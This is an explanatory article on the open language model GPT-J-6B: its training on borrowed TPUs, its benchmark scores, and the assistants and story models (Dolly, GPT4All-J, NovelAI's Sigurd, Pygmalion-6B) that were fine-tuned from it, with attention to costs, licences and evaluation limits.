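# Models and products built on GPT-J-6B: Dolly, GPT4All-J, NovelAI and Pygmalion

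## GPT-J-6B and the free computing that trained it

GPT-J-6B is an open language model with about six billion parameters, which Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released in June 2021. They trained it on chips that Google lent free of charge, and they let anyone download the model, change it and use it commercially. Over the next two years, companies and hobbyists turned it into chat assistants and storytelling tools. The data-software company Databricks used it to make Dolly, and the AI company Nomic used it to make GPT4All-J. The storytelling service NovelAI built a model called Sigurd from it, and hobbyists built the chat model Pygmalion-6B. None of them had to repeat the original training, which took far more computing than adapting the model.

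### Two developers and a loan of chips

Komatsuzaki described each person's role in the announcement, which was posted on a personal blog and dated 4 June 2021. Wang wrote the code, ran the experiments and built part of the interface that let outsiders try the model. Komatsuzaki proposed and planned the project, chose the model's settings and advised Wang. Komatsuzaki also thanked EleutherAI for "general assistance".

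EleutherAI was then a volunteer collective, less than a year old, that worked in the open on a Discord chat server. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recount in *EleutherAI* that it began in July 2020 to make a public replica of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had unveiled that year and kept on its own servers. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Journalists tended to credit the whole group with GPT-J. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J*, for example, attributed the model to a team of EleutherAI researchers. By 14 June, Clark (2021) had also covered GPT-J in the newsletter *Import AI 253*, and found it mysterious that Google was supplying computing for such models while hardly acknowledging it.

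GPT-J-6B started as a way to use idle hardware. In early 2021, EleutherAI was mainly working on a much larger model, GPT-NeoX, but a global shortage was delaying the graphics processors (GPUs) it needed. The group did have spare TPUs, the chips that Google designs for machine learning and rents out through its cloud service. Connor Leahy, a co-founder, still had free access to many of them from an earlier project on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. According to EleutherAI (2021), the group decided to use the spare TPUs to train a mid-sized model while it waited for the GPUs.

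The free access came from the TPU Research Cloud (TRC), a Google programme that lends TPUs to researchers. Google first called it the TensorFlow Research Cloud (TFRC), and both names appear in the records of GPT-J. Google's *TPU Research Cloud* page described a pool of more than 1,000 Cloud TPUs, with second- and third-generation devices available. Researchers apply, and Google grants those it accepts a temporary quota. In return, they must share their results through papers, open code or blog posts, and send Google feedback. The loan covers only the TPUs, so participants still pay for the small virtual machines that drive them and for storing the training data, though Google's *FAQ* describes these costs as "generally minimal".

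For GPT-J, TRC supplied TPU pods, groups of chips on a fast shared network. The pod that trained the model was a v3-256, with 256 third-generation processor cores. Google's engineers also gave Wang early access to a new kind of TPU machine, then in testing, that let users run their own code right beside the chips. *GPT-J 6B*, the model card that accompanies EleutherAI's download, states that the project "would not have been possible" without this computing.

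### What a base model does with a request

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. GPT-J is a base model, which means it has had only this training, on general text.

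When Databricks published Dolly in March 2023, *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) printed the unadapted GPT-J's replies next to Dolly's. One prompt was "Write a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe." Instead of a letter, GPT-J produced a brief history of Poe's fame, followed by what looks like the transcript of a panel discussion. In it, an invented speaker says, "You should never try to write a love letter to a dead person," and a second invented speaker goes on to talk about Poe's story "The Gold-Bug".

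GPT-J gave this odd reply because it had learned to continue documents, and on the web a sentence like that prompt might well appear above an article or a discussion about Poe. Nothing in its training marked some sentences as instructions to carry out. Databricks changed this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, in this case requests paired with suitable answers. The fine-tuned model's reply began "Dearest Edgar Allan Poe" and ended with a sign-off.

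Komatsuzaki's samples also show GPT-J continuing past what was asked. Asked for 75 times 10, it gave 750, then made up seven more arithmetic problems and answered those too. Given the title of a list of fun facts about geese and at most two opening facts, it added that geese are the world's biggest birds of prey and can fly at 1,000 miles per hour. Both claims are false, but they fit the list, and GPT-J produces probable continuations whether or not they are true. The model card warns readers never to rely on it for factual accuracy.

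### Size, data and training time

GPT-J has 6,053,381,344 parameters in 28 layers and can process up to 2,048 tokens at once. Wang trained it on 402 billion tokens from the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of mostly English text that EleutherAI had assembled because OpenAI had not released its own training data. The run took 383,500 steps, and each step adjusted the weights once, using about 1.05 million tokens, or 512 passages of the maximum length.

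A common rule of thumb turns these figures into an amount of computing:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The 6 comes from two stages of work. To make a prediction, the model uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much, so four more. The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which are a small share of the total for a model of this shape. For GPT-J it gives

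6 × 6.05 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.46 × 10²² FLOP,

and the model card lists 1.5 × 10²².

Komatsuzaki reported a training speed of 151,000 tokens a second. At that speed, 402 billion tokens take about 2.66 million seconds, or 31 days, some four days less than the "roughly five weeks" given in the announcement. Restarts, pauses to save the model and rounding would plausibly account for the difference, although Komatsuzaki did not break it down. The rule also implies that the pod performed about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, close to the 5.4 × 10¹⁵ in the announcement.

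That speed was 40% of the pod's theoretical maximum, or about 60% counting token comparisons and results recomputed to save memory. Much of it was due to Wang's new code library, Mesh Transformer JAX, built on Google's JAX software for numerical computing. GPT-J trained slightly faster than EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo, which processed 148,000 tokens a second on the same hardware but had only 2.7 billion parameters, less than half as many as GPT-J.

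Some of the gain came from the model's design, which otherwise stayed close to that of a GPT-3 model of similar size. Each layer has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. GPT-3 runs them one after the other. When a layer's weights are spread over many chips, the chips have to exchange and add up their partial results after each part, which slows training. Wang and Komatsuzaki ran both parts in parallel on the same input, so each chip could combine its own results first and the pod needed one exchange instead of two. *GPT NeoX 20B*, the paper on EleutherAI's next model, reports a 15% increase in training speed, with no visible harm to learning early in training. They also made the attention heads twice as wide as GPT-3's, again for speed, and adopted rotary embeddings, a newer way of encoding each token's position,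 for slightly better predictions.

### How it compared with GPT-3 in 2021

The model card compares GPT-J with OpenAI's models on several standard tests, with no worked examples given to the models. In LAMBADA, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. In HellaSwag, it has to choose the sensible ending to a short description from four options, and in PIQA, the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task.

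| Model | Training FLOP | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 1.5 × 10²² | 69.7% | 66.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 1.2 × 10²² | 70.3% | 67.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 76.2% | 78.9% | 81.0% |

GPT-J scored within two percentage points of the GPT-3 model nearest to it in size, though its training used about a quarter more computing. The full GPT-3, trained with around 20 times as much computing as GPT-J, was well ahead on HellaSwag but had a smaller lead on PIQA, where random guessing scores 50%.

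These comparisons are less precise than they look. The GPT-3 scores in the table are OpenAI's own, and small differences in how a tester poses the questions can shift a result. EleutherAI ran its own testing software on Curie, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold access to, and got 69.3%, 68.5% and 77.9%. In this fairer comparison, GPT-J scores slightly higher on LAMBADA and slightly lower on the other two tests. Some models' training data may also have included the test questions. OpenAI had failed to remove certain test material from GPT-3's training data, and EleutherAI had not checked the Pile against any test.

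For people outside the large companies, the more important column was the one showing whether the public could have the model. Phang and colleagues describe GPT-J as the largest publicly available English model of its type at release, not counting an 11-billion-parameter Megatron model that did worse than much smaller ones. EleutherAI released a larger model, with 20 billion parameters, in February 2022, and later wrote that by the end of that year even that one was tied for sixth place in size. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest closed ones by some months.

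### Why others could build on it

Wang and Komatsuzaki gave away GPT-J-6B itself, whereas OpenAI charged customers to send text to GPT-3 and receive text back. The copy of Wang's instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *mesh-transformer-jax* lists two downloads. The 9-gigabyte download contains only the weights, which are enough to run the model. The 61-gigabyte download also includes the internal state of the training program, so developers can continue training from where Wang stopped. The weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

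GPT-J could run on modest hardware by the standards of the field. Komatsuzaki said on Twitter that anything with slightly more than 12 gigabytes of memory would work in principle. The model's six billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 12 gigabytes. Fine-tuning required at least a TPU v3-8, which has a thirty-second of the cores in the pod that trained the model. Wang's repository included a step-by-step guide to fine-tuning and gave a speed of about 5,000 tokens a second. At that speed, one pass over 100 million tokens of stories or dialogue takes about five and a half hours, and the original 402 billion training tokens would have taken about two and a half years.

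GPT-J was still hard to use for anyone who lacked TPUs or didn't want to work in JAX. The code required a particular version of JAX, and Wang warned that any other version would produce "cryptic xmap errors". Most developers of language applications instead used transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face that loads many different models through the same few commands. Somebody had to rewrite GPT-J for that library and convert the weights to match.

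Volunteers converted GPT-J for Hugging Face's library over the summer of 2021. At first users had to install a copy of the library modified by a developer known as Finetune, as Andrea explained to the makers of another tool in *Support for GPT-J*. EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b Commit History* (2021) shows that a user called Kurumuz uploaded the converted weights to Hugging Face's site on 5 August 2021. The official library added GPT-J in September, and Hugging Face's *release notes* (2021) list Kurumuz among the four contributors. EleutherAI's model card thanks Kurumuz and Finetune for the conversion, along with EleutherAI members Stella Biderman and Eric Hallahan.

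Kurumuz has a link to NovelAI, one of the businesses that later used GPT-J. The Hugging Face account under that name belongs to Eren Doğan and shows activity on the page of a NovelAI model, genji-jp, but lists no position at the company. If Doğan was already working with NovelAI that summer, a future commercial user helped prepare GPT-J for everyone else, but the profile alone is not enough to confirm this.

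EleutherAI's model card describes GPT-J as "not intended for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation" and as unsuitable in its released form for dealing with the public. The Pile contains profanity and lewd and abrasive language, so the model could produce offensive text without warning, and EleutherAI recommended that a person select or filter the output before releasing it. The Apache licence imposes no such condition, so each developer who downloaded the weights could decide whether to follow the advice.

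## Dolly and GPT4All-J: experiments in cheap instruction tuning

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers. In mid-March, a Stanford team turned the smallest LLaMA into an assistant called Alpaca for less than $600. Later that month, Databricks applied the same method to GPT-J, which was almost two years old and weaker than the LLaMA models.

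### How Databricks made Dolly

The training data came from Stanford. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) gave 175 human-written requests and answers as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions. They had it generate about 52,000 different requests with answers, for under $500. In a blind comparison, five of the authors preferred the reply from Alpaca, the model trained on this data, 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

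Databricks kept Stanford's data and replaced LLaMA with GPT-J. The template in the *dolly-v1-6b Model Card* places each request below a short fixed introduction and ends with a heading for the response. A special marker shows where the response stops. After training on thousands of texts in this layout, the model is most likely to continue the heading with an answer to the request, followed by the end marker.

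The arithmetic of instruction tuning is nearly the same as in the original training. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, give a common version, in which only the answer counts towards the error:

L = −Σ log p(tⱼ | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens tⱼ of the answer

The model reads the request as context, but training doesn't reward it for predicting the request itself.

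Databricks trained the original Dolly for one epoch, meaning one pass through the 52,000 examples. This took 30 minutes on a single machine with eight 40 GB A100 GPUs. The downloadable checkpoint, dolly-v1-6b, is a different model that Databricks trained for ten epochs on the same hardware, which would take about five hours at the original speed. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told VentureBeat (2023) that training took "30 bucks, one server and three hours". Three hours matches neither version, and Databricks did not explain the difference.

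An outside developer repeated the experiment on a high-end workstation with two A6000 GPUs. According to *Dolly Replication*, the training took six hours. The developer published no scores, so the run shows that the recipe works on a workstation but not whether the result was as good as Dolly.

### Did the instruction data do the work?

Based on Dolly, Conover and colleagues suggested that much of the improvement in models like ChatGPT might come from focused instruction data "rather than larger or better-tuned base models". Their evidence was a handful of side-by-side samples. In one, asked for an advertisement for a used camera, GPT-J wrote what reads like a buyer's complaint about a scam, while Dolly wrote the advertisement.

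The samples show a change in behaviour, but Conover and colleagues chose them and never compared Dolly with ChatGPT. The quality was uneven. Asked for five science fiction books, Dolly listed *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice and included the fantasy novel *The Lord of the Rings*. In an example on the model card, it classified the gene-editing technique CRISPR as a product.

Testing the conclusion properly requires varying the base model and the instruction data separately. Wang and colleagues did this a few months later, though without GPT-J. They gave each tuned model 805 requests and had GPT-4 choose between its replies and those of text-davinci-003. With the same instruction data, Pythia 6.9B won 23.5% of the comparisons, LLaMA 7B won 48.6% and LLaMA-2 7B won 57.3%. Pythia is a later EleutherAI family of models trained, like GPT-J, on the Pile. The three models are almost the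 same size, but Pythia was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, LLaMA on one trillion and LLaMA-2 on two trillion.

Changing the data made a bigger difference to the win rate. LLaMA 13B won 21.9% of comparisons after training on the Alpaca data and 70.5% after training on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. This seems to favour Databricks, but GPT-4 tended to prefer replies with more distinct tokens, and ShareGPT's answers are more than five times as long as Alpaca's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, switching from Alpaca to ShareGPT raised the score only from 45.0% to 49.3%, while replacing Pythia with LLaMA-2 raised it from 34.8% to 49.2%.

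Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found a similar gap between style and knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's replies. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, LLaMA 13B's score fell from 20% to 15% after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The tuned models had learned to write in lists and sound confident, and the raters often missed their errors.

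Gudibande and colleagues did improve accuracy with narrower data, reaching 27% when they trained LLaMA 13B only on questions and answers in the style of the test. So fine-tuning can improve a specific skill, but a modest set of general conversations mostly changes how the model replies. They concluded that developers of open models should focus on better base models.

Researchers still disagree about how much fine-tuning adds. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in the original training, and that later tuning mainly selects a format. Critics point to tasks where performance keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the dispute measurable by looking for the shortest program that brings a given model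 to a given score. Any training data, added weights or prompts count as part of the program.

For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results. But models that had only been pretrained often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while models that had already had further training needed far smaller ones. These models were much newer than GPT-J, but if the pattern holds for older ones, Dolly's 30 minutes of training made abilities that GPT-J already had much easier to use. It could not supply the abilities that GPT-J lacked, so Databricks' comparison with ChatGPT fails for those abilities.

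### Why Nomic chose GPT-J

Nomic chose GPT-J for its licence. The company's first GPT4All model, released in March 2023, was LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on about 437,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project gained over 20,000 GitHub stars in a week and that its users badly wanted a model for commercial work. Meta allowed only research use of LLaMA, so Nomic repeated the training on GPT-J, which had no such restriction, and released GPT4All-J in April.

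Nomic also added multi-turn conversations, poems, raps and short stories to the data. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the poems, raps and stories from prompts that Nomic made by filling in templates such as "Write a [creative story type] about [NOUN] in the style of [PERSON]". Earlier versions of GPT4All had tended to discuss how they would write a piece instead of writing it.

The enlarged collection had about a million examples. Nomic's staff examined it in Atlas, the company's tool for mapping large sets of text, which places similar items close together. They found batches of nearly identical replies in dense clumps on the map and removed them, along with exact duplicates, badly formatted examples and prompts of fewer than ten characters, such as "The". About 800,000 examples remained, roughly fifteen times as many as Databricks had used.

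*GPT4All-J*, by Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, reports that the final training run took about eight hours on eight A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each and cost $200. Nomic AI's *Model Card for GPT4All-J* gives about 12 hours on the same kind of machine. All the experiments together cost around $5,000 in GPU time, which the cloud company Paperspace sponsored. Nomic had also spent about $800 on OpenAI's service to generate data for both GPT4All models. The $200 therefore covers only repeating the final run with settings and data that have already been worked out.

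Nomic used two further techniques to keep costs down. The first GPT4All relied on LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with

W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The program has to store and update far less during training. For the main GPT4All-J model Nomic trained all the weights, but it released a LoRA version too.

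Nomic also published a quantized version of the finished model that was small enough for ordinary computers. It uses four bits per weight, so each weight can take only 16 values, usually multiplied by a scale that a group of neighbouring weights shares. This shrinks the weights from 12 gigabytes to a little over 3, with some loss of precision. With Nomic's chat program, people could run the model on a normal processor without a GPU and without sending their text to anyone.

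### The scores that barely moved

Nomic tested its models on seven sets of questions without giving them worked examples. Besides PIQA and HellaSwag, the sets included BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and WinoGrande, which asks who or what an ambiguous sentence refers to. The two ARC sets and OpenBookQA contain school science questions. The averages below give each test equal weight.

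| Test | GPT-J | GPT4All-J | GPT4All-J, LoRA version | Dolly v1 | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 65.4 | 73.4 | 68.6 | 68.8 | 73.1 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag | 66.2 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
| WinoGrande | 64.1 | 64.7 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.9 |
| ARC easy | 62.2 | 54.9 | 56.4 | 62.9 | 52.5 |
| ARC challenge | 36.6 | 36.0 | 35.7 | 38.7 | 41.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 38.2 | 40.2 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
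| Average | 58.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

GPT4All-J's average was slightly below that of GPT-J, the model Nomic had started from. It scored eight points higher than GPT-J on BoolQ but seven points lower on the easier ARC questions. Dolly gained less than two points over GPT-J, and LLaMA 7B beat both tuned models without any instruction tuning. Anand and colleagues later admitted that GPT4All-J had not outperformed other prominent open models.

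These tests don't measure what instruction tuning changes, which is whether the model treats a prompt as a request, writes a full answer and stops. The testing software presents the possible answers and checks which one the model rates as most probable, so the model never has to write a reply. GPT-J can therefore do well on the tests even though it responds to a request for a love letter with an invented panel discussion.

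For version 1.1 of GPT4All-J, Nomic removed every training example containing the phrase "AI language model". For version 1.2, it also removed refusals such as "I'm sorry, I can't answer". Anyone chatting with the model should notice these changes, but all four versions had average benchmark scores between 57.8 and 58.6.

Databricks blamed Dolly's flat scores on the benchmarks, which it said failed to register the model's new behaviour, and they are clearly inadequate for judging an assistant. A less flattering explanation, which fits what Gudibande and colleagues found, is that the benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, and half an hour of training on Alpaca's examples added little of either.

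### Licences and Dolly 2.0

Taori and colleagues had prohibited commercial use of Alpaca because LLaMA's licence forbade it, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competitors, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. Switching to GPT-J removed only the first obstacle. Databricks still relied on text from an OpenAI model, in a dataset that Stanford had released under a non-commercial licence, so it offered Dolly's weights for research only. On the day of Dolly's launch, the programmer Simon Willison called the Alpaca examples "license-encumbered" and predicted that somebody would soon make a free substitute (Willison, 2023).

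Nomic took the opposite course and released GPT4All-J under Apache 2.0, although its data came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Anand and colleagues noted that OpenAI's terms prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI commercially. Nomic could license its own model, but it couldn't waive OpenAI's condition. It was unclear whether that condition affected a business that had only downloaded the weights and never dealt with OpenAI, so a cautious company could not rely on the Apache license alone.

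Databricks settled the question of commercial use, at least for its own model, by replacing the data. Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE for *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023) that people most often asked whether they could use the original Dolly commercially, and that the answer was "unfortunately 'no'". The company held a contest among its 5,000 employees, who wrote about 15,000 requests and answers, including summaries, brainstorming lists and love letters. On 12 April 2023 it released Dolly 2.0 and this dataset, both under terms that allowed commercial use.

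Databricks also stopped using GPT-J with Dolly 2.0, which it built on Pythia in three sizes. GPT-J's licence did not require this change. In Databricks' own tests, the new models scored lower than the old one. Databricks combined the scores from the same seven tests using a geometric mean (the seventh root of their product), which penalises a very low score more than an ordinary average does.

| Tuned model | Base model | Base model's score | Tuned model's score |
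|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly v1, ten epochs | GPT-J-6B | 0.566 | 0.583 |
| Dolly 2, 3B | Pythia 2.8B | 0.523 | 0.545 |
| Dolly 2, 7B | Pythia 6.9B | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| Dolly 2, 12B | Pythia 12B | 0.560 | 0.568 |

Databricks suspected that Dolly 2 scored below Dolly v1 because of the size and composition of its new dataset, but said that a firm answer would need more study. Going by Databricks' own figures, the base model seems to have mattered at least as much. The 7B version of Dolly 2 improved on its base, Pythia 6.9B, by 0.030, while Dolly v1 improved on GPT-J by 0.017. Dolly 2 still scored lower because Pythia 6.9B had started so far below GPT-J. The tuning looks like the main cause only for the 12B version, where a drop of about ten points on BoolQ accounted for much of the shortfall. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, which had no instruction tuning, scored 0.602, higher than every Dolly model.

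The staff-written examples had weaknesses that this table doesn't show. Databricks found that the 12B model had lost the original Dolly's ability to write a well-formatted letter, which Databricks had demonstrated with the love letter to Poe. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on the staff-written data, it won 13.7% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, compared with 21.9% when trained on Alpaca's data. However, it did better than the Alpaca version on school mathematics, and the two were close on average across six tests. The staff-written data gave Databricks clear commercial rights without an obvious loss of general ability, but the model's answers were somewhat less appealing.

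### What became of them

Databricks soon stopped updating Dolly. The model card for the GPT-J version directs visitors to Dolly 2, and Ecosyste.ms lists the last change to Dolly's code on 30 June 2023. By November 2026, Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy* covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Chinese open models such as Kimi and GLM, but did not mention Dolly. Databricks had also removed DBRX, a later model of its own, from its service in 2025.

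The staff-written dataset has lasted longer, since anyone can use it with a newer base model. Nomic added it to version 1.3 of GPT4All-J. AIKosh, an Indian government platform, still offered the data in August 2026 as *Databricks Dolly 15k*.

GPT4All survived by ending its dependence on GPT-J. For its next model, Snoozy, Nomic returned to LLaMA, using the 13-billion-parameter version because it scored better. Snoozy averaged 65.3 on the seven tests, seven points above GPT4All-J, but it was again subject to LLaMA's licence, which Nomic had moved to GPT-J to avoid. As better-funded organisations released open models, Nomic stopped trying to train ever better ones and concentrated on compressing other people's models and making them easy to run. Anand and colleagues reported that by August 2023 the GPT4All application supported more than 35 models and had over 50,000 monthly users, counting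 only those who had agreed to share data.

Nomic still offers the application on its page *Your Private and Local AI Chatbot*, next to a link to its newer product for businesses. Development appears to have slowed. Version 3.9.0 came out in February 2025 with fixes for the DeepSeek-R1 model, and AUR's *gpt4all-chat* (2023), a volunteer-maintained package for Arch Linux, had only reached version 3.10.0 by January 2026.

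## NovelAI, Pygmalion and other story and chat models in use

Databricks and Nomic fine-tuned GPT-J to answer requests instead of continuing them. For fiction, the model only needs to continue the text. A user writes the opening of a story, the model adds a few lines, and the user keeps, edits or discards them before writing more. NovelAI was selling such a service by June 2021, 21 months before Dolly, and hobbyists soon made free models for the same purpose.

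### NovelAI and Sigurd

NovelAI is a subscription website for writing stories with a language model, and it now also generates anime-style images. In 2021, CoreWeave, the cloud company that ran NovelAI's models on GPUs, described three groups of users. The largest group was authors. Another group played text adventures, in which the player types an action and the model writes what happens next. A third, growing group came for companionship with the characters. Users could edit any part of the text or have the model rewrite a passage.

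NovelAI made Sigurd by fine-tuning GPT-J on novels and short stories. This kind of tuning requires only more text, not pairs of requests and answers. Because the added text is all fiction, the model becomes more likely to produce narrative prose and less likely to produce news articles, computer code or forum posts.

NovelAI's *Models* reports that the company fine-tuned GPT-J on 300 million tokens and put out a first, experimental release on 16 June 2021, twelve days after the date on Komatsuzaki's announcement of GPT-J. An updated version came out the next day, a third on 28 June and a fourth in November. The speed of the first release is less surprising given how little training was involved. GPT-J's original training used about 1,340 times as many tokens. At the speed in Wang's fine-tuning guide, 300 million tokens would take about 17 hours on a single TPU v3-8, though NovelAI may have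 used other hardware.

Sources give different dates for the service's launch. CoreWeave gives late April 2021. NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates the open beta, which was available to subscribers, to 16 June. NovelAI's model page also gives June for the launch, but gives 16 July for Calliope, the smaller model supposedly released with the service. July is probably a mistake for June, since NovelAI calls Sigurd its second model on the same page. The April date may refer to an announcement or a closed test.

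CoreWeave, a supplier to NovelAI that was promoting its work for the company, reported that NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers. If those figures are roughly right, about one registered user in four was paying, which is good evidence of demand. It is much weaker evidence that Sigurd wrote well, because subscribers may have been attracted by the editor, the encrypted stories or the promise of "infinite freedom". CoreWeave quoted grateful users but did not compare Sigurd's prose with that of plain GPT-J or a competitor.

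### Genji-JP

In November 2021, NovelAI adapted GPT-J to Japanese. According to NovelAI's *Genji-JP 6B*, it fine-tuned the model on Japanese web novels, with computing from TRC. This was harder than making Sigurd because GPT-J had learned from mostly English text. Genji-JP also kept GPT-J's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI had built for GPT-2 from mainly English web pages. A common English word is usually one token, but a Japanese character can take two or three, so the limit of 2,048 tokens fits much less of a story in Japanese than in English.

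NovelAI published one sample on Genji-JP's model card. The prompt introduces a hero reborn in another world and breaks off just before the narrator names a newly acquired ability. In Genji-JP's continuation, the ability is precognition, followed by the power to absorb and command small crystals called demon fragments. This suits the genre, but a single sample chosen by the developer doesn't show how well the model usually writes.

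NovelAI's current documentation contradicts the card. It describes Genji as a fine-tune of Euterpe, a later model with 13 billion parameters, and dates Genji's release to November 2022. The card is almost certainly right about the weights that anyone can download. It lists exactly as many parameters as GPT-J has, and the first entry in NovelAI's *genji-jp* (2021) is dated 3 November 2021, two months before Euterpe came out. The documentation dates the second versions of both Genji and Euterpe to 6 February. NovelAI may have rebuilt Genji on Euterpe then and later described both versions of Genji as one.

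AI BunCho, a Japanese writing service with paid plans, had its own GPT-J model for novels. Osone's *japanese-novel-gpt-j-6b* lists Japanese web text and Wikipedia among the training data.

### NovelAI's later models

NovelAI's most capable model was based on GPT-J for about seven months. The company then moved to larger base models as other developers released them, though it trained its own for a period in 2023.

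| Model | Starting point | Parameters | First release | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigurd | GPT-J | 6 billion | June 2021 | Legacy |
| Euterpe | Fairseq 13B (Meta) | 13 billion | January 2022 | Legacy |
| Krake | GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20 billion | March 2022 | Retired |
| Clio | None, trained from scratch | 3 billion | May 2023 | Retired |
| Kayra | None, trained from scratch | 13 billion | July 2023 | Current |
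| Erato | Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | September 2024 | Current |
| Xialong | GLM-4.6 (Zhipu AI) | 355 billion | March 2026 | Current |

NovelAI trained Clio and Kayra on roughly 1.6 trillion tokens each, using its own cluster of H100 GPUs. The rule of thumb that gave GPT-J's computing cost gives, for Kayra,

6 × 13 billion × 1.6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

or more than eight times the computing behind GPT-J. Two years after starting out on a free base model, then, NovelAI was able to run a considerably bigger pretraining job than the one that had produced it. It didn't stay independent for long. For Erato it took Meta's Llama 3 and continued the training on hundreds of billions of tokens, which used more computing than the whole of Kayra. Xialong is a fine-tune of a Chinese open model. NovelAI still trains image models itself, and NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* reports 268,000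 GPU-hours for the newest one.

Subscribers could still choose Sigurd in November 2026, even though NovelAI had withdrawn the larger Krake and the much newer Clio. NovelAI may have kept Sigurd for its speed, which the company attributes to the model's small size. Another possible reason is Modules, add-ons that users train on their own texts to steer a model towards a subject or style. Sigurd and Euterpe, the only two legacy models, both work with the second version of Modules, but Krake never did. Withdrawing Sigurd would presumably make the modules trained for it useless.

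### Free models for storytelling

Hobbyists used much the same method as NovelAI but gave the weights away. hakurei's model card for *Lit-6B* describes training GPT-J on two gigabytes of light novels (short Japanese novels, usually illustrated and aimed at young readers), erotica and annotated literature. The annotations, in square brackets, give each text's title, author, genre and style. Because annotations marked as horror came before horror stories in training, the model learned to produce horror after them, and a user can steer it by typing a similar annotation. The card's example prompt gives H. P. Lovecraft's "The Dunwich Horror" as the title and continues with "When a traveler". In Lit-6B's continuation, the traveller reaches an unknown region, where "his thoughts turn inevitably towards the old gods and legends".

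KoboldAI, a volunteer project that makes free software for writing with language models, released several versions of GPT-J. It trained one of them, Skein, on light novels and interactive fiction, which are text games played by typing commands. According to KoboldAI's *Model Card for GPT-J-6B-Skein*, the developers removed passages from the game records that recurred whenever a player returned to the same place, along with messages such as "thank you for playing". They also used grammar-analysis software to expand the terse commands of old games into fuller sentences. A player of Skein can therefore write "> You ask about the experience of waking up" in the middle of a scene, and the model will continue from there.

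Skein was trained for about 14 hours at an average of 5,265 tokens a second, or about 265 million tokens in total. Sigurd was trained on 300 million, so volunteers could train a model on about as much text as a paid service had. The fields for test data and results on Skein's model card are empty, so the card can't be used to compare the two models' quality.

KoboldAI's Janeway is a version of GPT-J-6B for readers of science fiction and fantasy, trained on about 2,210 ebooks. Some of the books have genre labels that work like those in Lit-6B. Another version, Adventure, is for text games.

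### How Pygmalion-6B plays a character

Pygmalion-6B is a model for chatting with invented characters. PygmalionAI, a group of hobbyists, presented it as a proof of concept. PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-6b* identifies the weights as "experiment 2" from a logbook entry of 11 January 2023.

PygmalionAI started its model from a checkpoint, or saved set of weights, of ConvoGPT, a conversational version of GPT-J that had appeared under the same hakurei account as Lit-6B. According to PygmalionAI's *Pygmalion 6B*, it then trained the model on about 48.5 million tokens of dialogue with four A40 GPUs. The dialogue came from several sources, and a program wrote part of it. The collection was only 56 megabytes, or about 14 million tokens at around four characters per token, so the model probably went through it three or four times. Even counting the repeats, this training used less than a sixth as many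 tokens as Sigurd's.

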